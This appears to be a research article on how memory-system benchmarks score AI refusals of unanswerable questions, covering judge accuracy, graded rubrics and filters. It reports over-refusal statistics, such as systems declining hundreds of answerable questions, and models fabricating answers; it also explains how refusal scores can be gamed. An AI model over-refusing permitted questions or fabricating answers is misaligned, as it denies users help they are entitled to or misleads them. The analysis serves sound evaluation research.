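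LoCoMo's adversarial questions have no such explanations, only tempting wrong answers. When An adapted the prompt for these questions, he withheld the wrong answer from the judge. He found that a judge given a reference answer goes back to checking for a match, and then passes responses that assert the wrong answer. He also added an instruction to answer no if the response asserts a specific answer as fact. LongMemEval's prompt lacks this instruction, so its judge may pass a response that says the information is missing and then makes up an answer.

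*AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests built around unanswerable questions, avoids the problem by using one judge to detect refusals and another to mark correctness on answerable questions only.

### How far to trust the verdicts

Wu and colleagues checked LongMemEval's GPT-4o judge against human experts, using 30 responses per question type from each of two models. On the abstention questions, the judge was right about 29 of GPT-4o's responses and 27 of Llama 3.1 8B's, or 93% overall. On the other six question types it was right 98% of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the responses being open-ended. Three wrong verdicts in 30 could move a refusal score by ten percentage points if they all erred in the same direction. The check covered only GPT-4o as the judge, and An used the smaller GPT-4o mini.

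In An's own check, GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator on 95 of 100 responses. Chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.897. A second annotator with no stake in the result agreed with GPT-4o mini on 89%, and in 10 of the 11 disagreements accepted an answer that the model had rejected.

These figures are very weak evidence of how well a judge grades refusals. The LoCoMo half of the sample came from three answerable categories. The other half was 50 responses from LongMemEval, where 6% of the questions are unanswerable, so probably only about three of those responses were to unanswerable questions. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a memory test for AI agents, reports that its judge matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 responses, but those were also answers rather than refusals.

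A high agreement rate on refusals can mislead if refusals are rare. When An's system stored conversations as verbatim chunks, the judge accepted only 6.5% of its responses to LoCoMo's adversarial questions. A useless judge that rejected every response would have agreed with the actual judge 93.5% of the time.

A tester therefore needs two error rates. Let *s* be the share of real refusals that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of other responses that it wrongly accepts. If a system's true refusal accuracy is *r*, the measured score *m* is

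*m* = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*),

which gives

*r* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If *s* is 95% and *f* is 5%, An's 6.5% would correspond to a true refusal accuracy of under 2%. The system's other version, which stored extracted facts, scored 15.0%, and its true figure would be about 11%. The second version would still rank higher, but the ratio between the two refusal rates would rise from just over two to nearly seven. To estimate *s* and *f*, a tester has to hand-label a sample that contains plenty of both refusals and fabrications. The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every system.

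The best-known evidence against model judges comes from Penfield Labs, which does not say in its post whether it has a commercial interest in memory software. It generated deliberately wrong but on-topic answers to all 1,540 answerable LoCoMo questions and had GPT-4o mini score them with the prompts from published evaluations. GPT-4o mini accepted 62.81% of the vague answers, which identified the topic but missed every specific detail, and only about 11% of answers with a specific error, such as a wrong name or date.

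The judge's instructions probably explain much of the difference between this result and An's. An told the judge to be strict and reject partial answers. Many memory papers use a prompt like Mem0's, which tells the judge to be generous if an answer touches on the same topic as the reference. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) still used such a prompt in October 2026, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The samples also differed, because An's annotators marked ordinary responses, while Penfield Labs wrote responses to fool the judge.

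A lenient judge distorts a comparison between systems only if one gives more vague answers than the other. A gap of 20 points between two systems that both give specific answers could be sound, so Penfield Labs go too far in concluding that differences smaller than 63 points can't be interpreted.

Both of their percentages come from answers to answerable questions, so neither is an error rate for refusals. But on those 1,540 questions a refusal scores zero, while a vague answer like the ones Penfield Labs wrote has a 63% chance of earning a point. A system that can't find the date of a trip would therefore likely score better by replying that the user traveled "at some point that spring" than by saying it doesn't know.

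### What pass or fail discards

Answers to the Italian restaurant question can differ a lot in usefulness and still get the same pass or fail. Mentioning the Korean restaurants helps the user in the same way as mentioning the niece's cake, but a bare "I don't know" also passes. Among the failures, a guess that the system labels as a guess at least gives the user a reason to check it.

A rubric with five levels can keep these differences. This one is made up for illustration.

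| Level | What the response does |
|---|---|
| 4 | Tells the user that the answer is missing or the premise is false, and adds a related fact that the record supports |
| 3 | Tells the user that the answer is missing, and adds nothing |
| 2 | Makes no unsupported claim, but does not tell the user that the answer is missing |
| 1 | Gives an unsupported answer but labels it as a guess |
| 0 | Gives an unsupported answer as fact, whatever else the response contains |

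The next table applies the rubric to five responses to the restaurant question. The first is a shortened version of Hindsight's response, and the rest are invented. The third column gives the likely verdict under LongMemEval's prompt.

| Response | Kind | Pass or fail | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have no information about Italian restaurants, but you've tried four Korean ones." | Refusal with the nearby fact | Pass | 4 |
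| "I don't know." | Bare refusal | Pass | 3 |
| "Do you mean the Korean restaurants?" | Clarifying question | Probably fail | 2 |
| "Two or three, I think, but I'm not sure." | Hedged guess | Fail | 1 |
| "I don't have a full list, but you've tried four Italian restaurants." | Refusal followed by a fabrication | Should fail, might pass | 0 |

A pass-or-fail judge is most likely to wrongly accept the last response, because its opening sounds like an admission that information is missing. A judge given An's extra instruction should reject it.

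The rubric also gives different grades to the two hard-to-classify responses that Vectorize published, both of which were marked wrong. The one that corrected Shinjuku to Harajuku gets a 4 if the record supports the rest of what it told the user. The one that corrected the user's job title without saying so gets a 2. Both grades are higher than the 0 for an invented restaurant count.

Grading responses by level instead of pass or fail can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose System X responds to ten unanswerable questions with six bare refusals and four confident fabrications, while System Y responds with five refusals that add a related fact and five hedged guesses. X has the higher pass rate (60% to 50%), but Y has the higher average level (2.5 to 1.8) because its refusals are more helpful and its failures less harmful.

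### Graded schemes in use

LoCoMo-Plus, Li, Guo and colleagues' extension of LoCoMo, labels factual and commonsense answers as correct, partial or wrong. For example, if the user ate grilled salmon for dinner, "seafood" is partial. A partial answer seems to earn half a point, since one model's commonsense score of 48.44% equals 46.5 points on 96 questions. Adversarial questions have no partial label. A response is correct if it refuses or says the event never happened, and wrong if it invents an answer.

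Li, Guo and colleagues argue that adversarial questions have a precise boundary between right and wrong, so a middle level would only add ambiguity. This is convincing for a bare refusal or a confident fabrication, but less so for a clarifying question, which neither refuses nor invents anything. Their rule would also probably pass the Harajuku response that LongMemEval's judge failed, so the boundary differs between the two benchmarks.

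Liu and colleagues grade refusals on a scale from 0 to 3. A response gets 0 if it gives the tempting wrong answer as fact, and 1 if it is uncertain but doesn't clearly reject the premise. Responses that recognize that the information may not be available score higher. Unlike An, they show the judge the tempting answer, along with a category number that identifies the question as adversarial. This makes the expected fabrication easy to recognize, but the judge has to count a match against the response. The rule for 0 also doesn't mention other fabrications, such as answers the benchmark's makers didn't anticipate.

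*EviMem* (Li, He and colleagues, April 2026) reports a graded score and a pass rate that rank two memory systems differently on LoCoMo's adversarial questions. The paper's own system, also called EviMem, keeps searching until a language model judges the evidence sufficient or three rounds have passed. The other, MIRIX, is an existing system that divides its store among several specialized agents. For the graded score, GPT-4 reasons step by step and then gives each response 1 to 5 points. For the pass rate, a judge compares the response with a reference answer. The comparison also includes a version of EviMem that searched the raw conversation by keyword.

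| System | Average grade (1 to 5) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| EviMem | 1.94 | 55.1% |
| MIRIX | 1.92 | 57.9% |
| EviMem with raw text only | 2.40 | 29.8% |

EviMem beats MIRIX by 0.02 on the grade and loses by 2.8 percentage points, or about 12 responses, on the pass rate. Both gaps are small, but the reversal between the two versions of EviMem is much larger. The raw-text version has the best grade in the table and the worst pass rate. The two scores clearly reflect different standards. EviMem's passing responses averaged at most about 2.7 out of 5, and that assumes every failing response got the minimum grade of 1.

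Neither score seems to measure refusal. Li, He and colleagues first describe the adversarial questions as unanswerable, but later write that only 2 of the 446 have "Not mentioned" as the correct answer and that nearly all the others have a real one. They instruct their judge to mark "I don't know" as wrong whenever a reference answer exists. The other 444 are presumably the questions for which LoCoMo stores only a tempting wrong answer. If so, the judge gave credit for fabrications, as in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, and MIRIX's higher pass rate may mean that it produced more of those wrong answers.

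In their error analysis, they class EviMem's refusals on these questions as "false abstentions" and report that 92.6% of them came only after the system had used up all three rounds of searching. If the questions really have no answer, the system was behaving as it should. The study is good evidence that two scales can disagree, but it can't show which system is better at refusing.

### Objections to grading, and replies

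The numbers attached to the levels are arbitrary. In the example of Systems X and Y, a tester might give a bare refusal 4 points, the same as a helpful one, and a hedged guess only half a point. X would then lead Y by 2.4 to 2.25. This scoring may be sensible for a question about a dose of medicine, since a user in a hurry could act on the guess.

Pass-or-fail scoring is open to the same objection, because giving one point for levels 3 and 4 and none for the rest is also a choice of values. A better remedy is to publish how many responses fall at each level. If one system has at least as many responses as its rival at or above every level, and more at or above at least one, it wins under any values that rise with the levels. Here X has more responses at level 3 or above (six to five) and Y has more at level 1 or above (ten to six), so the result depends on the values chosen, and the tester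 has to defend that choice.

More levels also create more boundaries for judges to disagree about. One way around this is to ask the judge four yes-or-no questions. Does the response tell the user that the answer is missing or the premise is false? Does it give an unsupported answer? Does it label that answer as a guess? Does it add a related fact that the record supports? A simple program can then convert the four replies into one of five grades.

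Several judges can vote on each of these questions. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a benchmark for personalized assistants, has three model judges decide whether a response meets each yes-or-no criterion and takes the majority verdict. Three people labeled 100 of these decisions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% to 95% of the time, and the majority verdict matched the annotators best when the judges were unanimous. A tester with limited time could therefore check by hand only the split votes and a small sample of the unanimous ones.

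A judge can disagree with human annotators and be right. Li, Guo and colleagues give the example of a response that dated Melanie's charity race to a Saturday. Two human annotators marked it wrong because the reference answer was a Sunday. The judge had the relevant passage, in which Melanie says the race was "last Saturday", and marked the response correct. Their judge's agreement with the two annotators was 0.80 and 0.82, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. According to Penfield Labs, that check covered only the new questions in LoCoMo-Plus, so it would not have tested the judge on refusals either.

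Cost is a weaker objection because a judge can answer all four questions in one call. Three judges would need 1,338 calls to mark LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions. *AbstentionBench* compared three judges on human-labeled responses and chose the small Llama 3.1 8B to save time and money. Detecting a refusal is easier than grading one, so a small model would need a separate check before a tester used it with the rubric. The top level costs more to grade because the judge also needs the relevant part of the record to confirm the added fact.

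Scores also depend on which model is the judge, as AutoMem's developer warned about "gpt-4o", a name whose underlying model changes. *From Memory Access to Evidence Sufficiency* (2026) had two judges mark the same answers from MIRIX. On LoCoMo's answerable questions, MIRIX scored 70.91% with Qwen3.8-27B as the judge and 75.84% with GPT-5.4 mini. On LongMemEval, the scores were 50.80% and 57.80%. A reader comparing systems scored by different judges could easily mistake a more lenient judge for a better memory system.

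Rankings are more stable than scores if the same judge marks every system. In that study the same system came first under both judges. *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (2026) had four models score the same answers from three methods, and all four put the same method first, even though some of the judges agreed only moderately (correlations between pairs ranged from 0.64 to 0.85). An had seven judges from five companies mark the answers from his two versions, and the version using verbatim chunks scored 13 to 17 points higher than the one using extracted facts with every judge.

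Rankings are less reliable when systems have close scores. When Li, He and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 rescore EviMem's responses, its overall score fell by only 1.3 points, but its adversarial score rose by 4.5 points, more than the gap between EviMem and MIRIX, and its multi-hop score fell by 12. They argue that the ranking is still reliable because the same judge scored all the systems. That holds only if a change of judge would move MIRIX's score by a similar amount, which they didn't test because they rescored only EviMem. Testers who save every response can have a new judge rescore all the systems, which costs far less than rerunning them.

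## Whether a high refusal score shows that a system knows what it lacks

Even if a judge identified every refusal correctly, the score wouldn't show why the system refused. Suppose someone asks what Caroline's charity race raised awareness for, and a memory system replies that it has no record of this. The reply counts as correct whether the system found the passage about the race and identified Melanie as the runner, found nothing about a race and so had no misleading passage to answer from, or gives the same reply to most questions.

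The table calls these explanations recognition, ignorance and caution, and gives the behavior that each one predicts in two other situations.

| Explanation | After retrieving more of the record | On an answerable question, with the evidence retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition: the system notices that the evidence is missing | Still refuses | Answers |
| Ignorance: the system has retrieved too little to be tempted | Refuses less often | Answers |
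| Caution: the system declines readily, whatever the question | Still refuses | Often refuses |

Real systems mix the three, so experiments can only suggest which one contributes most.

### More to read, fewer refusals

The LoCoMo team's experiments in 2024 gave the first sign that a system can score higher on refusal when it has seen less text. When Maharana and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's text limit from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, its score on single-hop questions rose from 31.7 to 56.4, but its score on adversarial questions fell from 13.1 to 2.1. If the test used the multiple-choice format of LoCoMo's released scripts, a score of 2.1 means that the model almost always chose the tempting wrong answer instead of refusing. Retrieving more dialogue also lowered the adversarial score, while retrieving more summaries raised it slightly, perhaps because summaries leave out many of the details that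 could serve as wrong answers.

GPT-3.5 is outdated, and a model can still refuse unanswerable questions after reading a long text. In the later tests by Li, Guo and colleagues, the best model scored 73% on adversarial questions after reading whole conversations. But An found a similar pattern with GPT-4o in a more carefully controlled experiment, which compared two versions of his memory system that differed only in whether they stored the conversation as verbatim chunks or as extracted facts. The version with chunks correctly answered 65.1% of LoCoMo's 1,540 answerable questions, compared with 39.7% for the version with facts, but it refused only 6.5% of the adversarial questions, compared with 15.0%. A human annotator agreed with the model judge on all 50 adversarial responses they labeled, although only five of those were refusals.

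An thinks the model repeats tempting details it finds in the chunks, whereas the sparser store of facts more often returns nothing that could pass for an answer. He writes that the adversarial score "rewards storing less rather than extracting better". He later tested a store that held both the chunks and the facts. The model refused about 21 of the 446 adversarial questions with chunks alone, 46 with facts alone and 31 with both. Adding the original text to the facts therefore removed most of their advantage, as we would expect if the model refuses because it lacks the tempting details. The combined store's small gain over chunks alone could be due to chance.

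The most extreme case is on LongMemEval, where a version that kept only the last five turns of each history passed 28 of the 30 abstention questions but only 31 of the other 470. Among systems that used verbatim chunks, a plain search that fetched ten chunks led to 21 correct refusals out of 30, while An's main system, which fetched 15, made 14. The two systems also searched in different ways and the sample is tiny, so this is only weak evidence that fetching five more chunks can reduce correct refusals.

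The same thing can happen when a model searches the web. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compared several sources of documents and found that web search gave the best answer accuracy but lower accuracy on questions the model should have declined to answer. A source with consistently poor results came second on abstention. This may be partly because only 13% to 22% of what the searches returned for unanswerable questions was evidence that the question had no answer. A record of private conversations probably contains even less of this evidence, since people seldom mention what they didn't do.

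### Refusals of questions that have answers

A system that is merely cautious should also refuse some answerable questions. Shu and colleagues counted refusals on all 1,986 LoCoMo questions by their own system, REMem, and the open-source versions of Graphiti and Mem0, all with GPT-4.1 mini as the language model. They report the total number of refusals, with precision and recall. The other figures in this table are estimates calculated from those.

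| System | All refusals | Of unanswerable questions | Of answerable questions | Refusal accuracy | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | 954 | 373 | 581 | 83.6% | 38% |
| REMem | 344 | 253 | 91 | 56.8% | 6% |
| Mem0 | 90 | 36 | 54 | 8.1% | 4% |

Graphiti has by far the highest refusal accuracy, but most of its refusals were mistakes, because it also declined 581 questions that the record answers. Shu and colleagues, who have an interest in the result, rank the systems by F1, which puts REMem first with 64%, ahead of Graphiti with 53%. They counted empty responses as refusals, so technical faults could have raised Graphiti's score on unanswerable questions and added to its over-refusals on answerable ones.

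Graphiti's refusals are still more selective than random ones. If REMem had refused extra questions at random until it matched Graphiti's refusal accuracy of 83.6%, it would have refused about 64% of the answerable questions, compared with Graphiti's 38%. Something in the material Graphiti retrieves, or in the model's reading of it, therefore helps separate answerable from unanswerable questions, though Graphiti still refuses many answerable ones. The counts don't show how many of the 581 over-refusals happened because the search missed the evidence.

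Mem0's results suggest that having little stored information leads a system to refuse only if the model treats the lack of evidence as a reason to refuse. According to Shu and colleagues, Mem0 discarded most of the statements it had extracted and kept only a few details. Its overall answer score was close to Graphiti's (49.7 versus 52.5), yet it refused less than a tenth as often.

Document-based systems show the same ambiguity. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a Japanese and English test of how well models use retrieved documents, measures over-refusal separately. Claude Sonnet 4 scored notably high in both languages on the questions that called for refusal, but the paper also reports that models tended to refuse when they had enough information to answer. It suggests that a model may refuse because it is poor at working out an answer from the documents. If so, a developer who made the model refuse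 less often without improving its reasoning would turn some over-refusals into wrong answers.

### Passages that do not settle the question

Testing whether a system recognizes missing information requires passages that are close to the topic but don't contain enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes it sufficient. By the same standard, the passage about Melanie's race is insufficient for the question about Caroline's, however closely the wording matches.

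A tester can apply this definition without knowing the right answer, which makes it suitable for unanswerable questions. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label 115 difficult question-context pairs, and its labels matched the human labels on 93% of them. They used the human labels to sort the responses of five models. The table shows how often each model refused in the 63 sufficient and 52 insufficient cases, and how often it answered wrongly in the insufficient ones.

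| Model | Refused, sufficient context | Refused, insufficient context | Wrong answer, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.8% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.2% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |

All five models, which date from 2024, refused far more often when the context was insufficient. This is good evidence that they recognized when information was missing, because a model that refused everything or refused at random would not show such a gap. But the recognition was unreliable. Gemini 1.5 Pro could label contexts accurately when asked to, yet it gave a wrong answer in 40% of the insufficient cases. A model that can judge whether evidence is sufficient doesn't necessarily use that ability before answering.

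Joren and colleagues also report that models refuse less once they have search results, which they regard as a loss of the ability to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusals fell from 100% of questions to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%. The drop is weaker evidence of this loss than it appears, because search can make questions answerable. Gemini's 100% is for FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, and the retrieved pages were sufficient for 77% of them. A system that refused exactly when the context was insufficient would have refused about 23%, so Gemini's overall rate was only slightly too low. Claude's 52% was too high if it comes from the same questions.

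In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) separated missing evidence from false evidence by asking the same questions with different passages. In the missing condition, a search engine supplied five related passages that did not contain the answer. In the misleading condition, one of the five passages had originally contained the answer, but the answer was replaced with a wrong name, year or number. For example, in a passage about the singer Tami Lynn, her name was replaced with Anne Archer. The test used three small open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters.

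When told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of the questions with missing evidence. They answered 41.6% of the questions with a misleading passage, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. General caution can't be the main explanation for the refusals, because a cautious model would have declined both kinds of question. The models were responding to whether the passages seemed to contain an answer. Asking them to reason step by step first changed little.

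Setiawan counts every answer in the misleading condition as a failure, which is harsh. The prompt told the models to use only the passages, and nothing in the passages contradicted the planted name, so the models could have caught the error only from their own knowledge. Setiawan also tested a check that used this knowledge. The model answered once with the passages and once without, and declined if the two answers conflicted. This reduced the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but it also lost many correct answers to other questions. A memory system can't use this check for private facts, because the language model has no knowledge of its own about the user's sister or dentist. When An gave GPT-4o no retrieved text, it got only 2.3% of 699 LoCoMo questions right.

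A refusal may also show only that the model followed its instructions. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model correctly answered 83.7% of questions about well-known people and organizations without any documents. When given three true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from them, it refused every time. It could name Colin Kaepernick's football team unaided, yet said "Not enough information" when the search had missed the relevant passage. The two conditions necessarily had different instructions, so the comparison isn't exact. A memory system should follow such an instruction, since its answers should come from the record. But the perfect refusal rate doesn't measure what the model knew, and the off-topic passages contained no plausible wrong answers.

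### Making a system refuse more often

If low refusal scores came from a simple reluctance to refuse, developers could fix them with a filter. An tried three on his verbatim-chunk system, with GPT-4o mini as the answering model:

- A relevance threshold refused if the best passage scored below a cut-off for its match with the question.
- A sufficiency check asked the model, before it responded, whether the passages contained the answer.
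- An answer check let the model respond first, then replaced the response with a refusal if the model judged that the passages didn't support it.

The answerable questions in this test were the 699 multi-hop, temporal and open-domain ones, without the easier single-hop category.

| Filter | Adversarial questions refused | Answerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 43.1% to 44.6% in two runs |
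| Relevance threshold of 0.1 | 55.6% | 25.3% |
| Relevance threshold of 0.2 | 59.2% | 21.9% |
| Relevance threshold of 0.3 | 63.5% | 17.9% |
| Sufficiency check | 59.4% | 25.6% |
| Answer check | 58.1% | 22.3% |

The sufficiency check was only a little more selective than refusing at random, although the middle column alone would suggest that each of these filters had greatly improved the system. The check prevented about 217 fabrications and lost about 133 correct answers, which would be acceptable to someone who considers a fabrication as bad as a correct answer is good. Replacing a random half of the system's responses with refusals would have prevented about 199 fabrications and lost 156 correct answers.

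Tightening the relevance threshold was worse than a coin toss. Between 0.1 and 0.3, the filter removed 18% of the remaining fabrications and 29% of the remaining correct answers. This makes sense given how the adversarial questions work, because a question about Caroline's race matches the passage about Melanie's very well. A multi-hop question, whose evidence lies in several places, may have no single passage that matches so closely. (The jump from no filter to a threshold of 0.1 partly reflects a different prompt, since An also removed a rule that discouraged refusing. The later steps don't have this problem.)

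An concludes that none of the filters escapes the trade-off and that the same pattern appears on LongMemEval, but the LongMemEval figures look more encouraging. The sufficiency check raised correct refusals from 16 to 28 of the 30 abstention questions, while accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 63.2% to 50.2%. It therefore prevented 12 of 14 failures and lost about a fifth of the correct answers. That is still a large loss, but the filter clearly blocked wrong answers to the abstention questions at a much higher rate than correct answers to the others. GPT-4o mini may be better at detecting that a record mentions Harajuku and not Shinjuku than at tracking which of two friends ran a race.

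### Advice to be careful

Instructions and stored lessons can also change how readily a model refuses. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers general questions by searching Wikipedia. Unlike the memory in LoCoMo, this agent's memory holds lessons from earlier tasks instead of facts about a user. The agent retrieves up to two of these lessons for each new question.

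They built each memory from 200 training questions and tested it on 400 others from the same dataset, half of them unanswerable. A refusal, a correction of a false premise or a request for clarification counted as acceptable on the unanswerable half. The table gives results for the model DeepSeek-V3.2 on KUQ, a crowdsourced dataset with six kinds of unanswerable question. Expel is a published method that stores reflections and successful patterns of action. A workflow is a titled, step-by-step procedure taken from one successful task. Peng and colleagues devised the joint score, which uses weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

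| Addition to the agent | Acceptable responses | Answer accuracy | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 51.0% | 41.6 |
| Expel memory | 33.0% | 51.5% | 46.0 |
| Written hint | 60.7% | 44.7% | 49.5 |
| Written hint and Expel memory | 87.5% | 38.0% | 52.9 |
| Workflow memory | 60.8% | 50.2% | 53.4 |

The written hint was an instruction to "abstain from answering" if the agent had no valid answer, with a list of cases such as false assumptions and missing information. The basic prompt covered only how to search and submit an answer. The hint tripled the rate of acceptable responses, but the agent lost about one correct answer in eight. Adding Expel's lessons to the hint raised the rate of acceptable responses to 87.5% and the loss to one correct answer in four. Tan and colleagues take the lower accuracy as a sign of over-refusal and warn against treating a higher rate of acceptable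 responses as greater reliability.

The hint and the workflow memory produced almost the same rate of acceptable responses, 60.7% and 60.8%, but the hint lowered answer accuracy by more than six points and the workflows by less than one. The two agents would look equal on a refusal score alone. The workflows seem to have helped the agent choose which questions to decline, whereas the hint made it more reluctant in general. But with the model Qwen3-235B, workflows raised acceptable responses only from 20.2% to 30.8%, while the hint raised them to 60.8%.

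These changes can be compared with An's filters by the share of failures on unanswerable questions that each prevented and the share of correct answers that each lost.

| Change | Failures prevented | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing half of all questions at random | 50% | 50% |
| Relevance threshold of 0.1, LoCoMo | 50% | 41% |
| Sufficiency check, LoCoMo | 54% | 43% |
| Sufficiency check, LongMemEval | 86% | 21% |
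| Written hint, KUQ | 51% | 12% |
| Written hint and Expel memory, KUQ | 84% | 25% |
| Workflow memory, KUQ | 51% | 2% |

A larger gap between the two columns is stronger evidence that the system is recognizing something about the questions. The rows come from different models and datasets, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that a system can lose anywhere from 2% to 43% of its correct answers for a similar improvement in refusal.

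Tan and colleagues also tested how the lessons worked. In one experiment, the agent received the lessons but used the search results from a run without them. In another, it received no lessons but used the search results from a run that had them. The lessons alone generally preserved more of the improvement than the search results alone, especially on KUQ. The improvement came mostly from a change in how the agent decided whether to answer, and less from better searching.

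That policy did not transfer well to other questions. When the agent used lessons from KUQ on UAQFact, a dataset built from a store of structured facts, three of the four memory methods raised DeepSeek's acceptable responses by about 2 to 7 points but lowered its accuracy so much that the joint score fell. The fourth method's joint score was also slightly below that of the agent without memory. The lessons made the agent more reluctant to answer in general but did not help it tell which of the new questions it should decline.

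Refusing more often doesn't always lower accuracy. In a single run with GPT-5.5, three of the memory methods raised acceptable responses by 2.75 points on average over two datasets and answer accuracy by 3 points. Those gains amount to about six questions in each half of a test, so they could easily change in a second run. They are at least consistent with a system recognizing what it lacks, since a model that was only more cautious should not have answered more questions correctly.

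### When the score becomes a target

A developer can raise a system's refusal accuracy without making it better at recognizing when it lacks an answer. Storing less, retrieving less, raising the threshold for answering, or adding a stern instruction to the prompt will all do this. Each is easier than teaching a model to keep track of who did what.

Adding answer accuracy to the target limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Without a filter, An's system gave about 312 correct answers and 48 correct refusals, for 360 points on that test's 1,145 questions. With the sufficiency check, it gave 179 correct answers and 265 correct refusals, for 444 points. A developer tuning for the highest total would therefore keep the check, even though it discards more than two-fifths of the correct answers.

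When a correct answer and a correct refusal earn one point each, the same arithmetic that rewards guessing on some questions can teach a model to be cautious about whole types of question. Suppose that a model can't tell which questions of a certain type are unanswerable, that a share *u* of them are, and that it would answer a share *a* of the others correctly. Refusing them all pays when

*a* < *u* / (1 − *u*).

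With LoCoMo's mix of questions, the threshold is 446/1,540, or 29%. A model that gets only a quarter of its multi-hop questions right would score higher by refusing them all, if the share of unanswerable questions among them were the same as in the full set. In sets with equal numbers of both kinds, such as those Tan and colleagues used, the threshold is 100%, so a model that can't tell the two kinds apart would score higher by refusing everything if it got even one answerable question wrong. The proportion of unanswerable questions chosen for the benchmark would then determine how cautious the trained model becomes.

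Training meant to make a model refuse more can also make it refuse less. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved passages, after replacing 400 of the answers with "I don't know", and expected it to refuse more. They chose the 400 at random for one version and chose questions with insufficient context for another. On Musique, a set of questions that require several facts, the original model refused 11.8% of the time and gave wrong answers 59.4% of the time. The version trained to refuse when context was insufficient refused 2.2% of the time and gave wrong answers 74.8% of the time. The version with random replacements did about the same.

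Some of this may be due to how the researchers selected the final model. Training was unstable, so they kept whichever saved version gave the most correct answers, a rule that gives no credit for refusing. The "I don't know" examples had a slight effect, since a model trained on the original 2,000 answers never refused. One small model from 2024 is too little evidence for a general conclusion about training, but it shows that adding refusals to the training data doesn't always produce a model that refuses.

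A target would be harder to meet through ignorance or caution if it were based on pairs of questions, one answerable and the other nearly identical but unanswerable. For example, the answerable question could be what Melanie's charity race raised awareness for, and the unanswerable one what Caroline's did. The tester would supply the same passages for both, including the one about the race, and give a point only if the system answered the first correctly and declined the second. A system that always or never refused would score zero, and one that refused half the questions at random would pass at most a quarter of the pairs. Developers could still train a system to compare the names in the question with those in the passage. It would then get full marks on pairs like this one but be just as likely to invent a price for the blue bicycle.

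## Whether the test questions resemble what users ask

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a memory system's refusal accuracy on a benchmark and its behavior with real users. The nearest evidence compares scores on one set of constructed questions with scores on another, and the two can differ greatly. *Route to Remember* tested three ways of supplying a user's history to the same model and used the same judge to mark the responses. This table shows how often the model correctly declined to answer on two benchmarks.

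| What the model read | HaluMem, details never mentioned | LoCoMo, adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Raw dialogue | 69.3% | 2.5% |
| All extracted facts | 70.5% | 3.4% |
| Facts found by a search | 89.1% | 4.7% |

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), the first benchmark in the table, uses chats between simulated users and an assistant. It has 3,467 questions in six categories. The 828 "memory boundary" questions are about details the user never gave. Another 769 contain a claim that the system should correct because it contradicts the record. None of the six memory systems tested reached 70% accuracy overall, but all did comparatively well on these two categories. Chen, Niu and colleagues conclude that the systems can recognize unknown or misleading information.

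The LoCoMo scores cast doubt on that conclusion. A boundary question may ask for a salary or an exact body weight that appears nowhere in the record, so a search finds no figure that could be mistaken for the answer. But a search on LoCoMo's adversarial question about Caroline's charity race finds the passage about Melanie's, which could be mistaken for the answer. The same study's verification step raised the adversarial score to 73.1%, so the low LoCoMo scores don't come from a scorer that rejects refusals.

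A system can also do well on boundary questions while remembering very little. *Route to Remember* trained one model on each user's history instead of giving it text to read. The model answered 9.0% of basic factual questions correctly but got 88.8% on boundary questions. Removing the examples of refusals from a similar model's training data lowered its boundary score to below 4%. The refusals were therefore a trained habit, and are weak evidence that the model had noticed a gap in its knowledge.

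### Other ways for an answer to be missing

Swapped speakers and false premises aren't the only reasons a record can fail to settle a question. A user may have given two different dates for the same wedding, or have two friends called Tom. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) cover six kinds of defect in *RefusalBench*. They started with questions that leading models could answer and used 176 recipes to alter the question or the text supplied with it. In one case, "the East India Company" became "the company", and the passage gained a sentence about the Dutch East India Company.

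Each recipe has one of three intensities. At low intensity the question still has an answer, and a system that refuses loses the point. At medium and high intensity the system should refuse. Four language models wrote the alterations, and every model acting as a checker had to approve each one. A human expert then accepted 93.1% of a sample from the single-document version and 88.3% of a sample from the multi-document version.

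Muhamed and colleagues define "refusal accuracy" more strictly than memory benchmarks do, because they also require the model to name the right reason for refusing. Among more than 30 models, Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest with one document (73.0%) but only 36.1% with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 scored highest (47.4%). The table shows refusing and naming the right reason separately, averaged across models.

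| Defect | Example | Refused, one document | Right reason, one document | Refused, several documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean an animal or sports equipment | 49.9% | 31.4% | 67.6% |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million | 87.7% | 82.7% | 55.8% |
| Missing information | The text doesn't name the chief executive | 88.5% | 88.1% | 43.1% |
| False premise | The question assumes a "Mars division" that doesn't exist | 95.7% | 53.2% | 88.1% |
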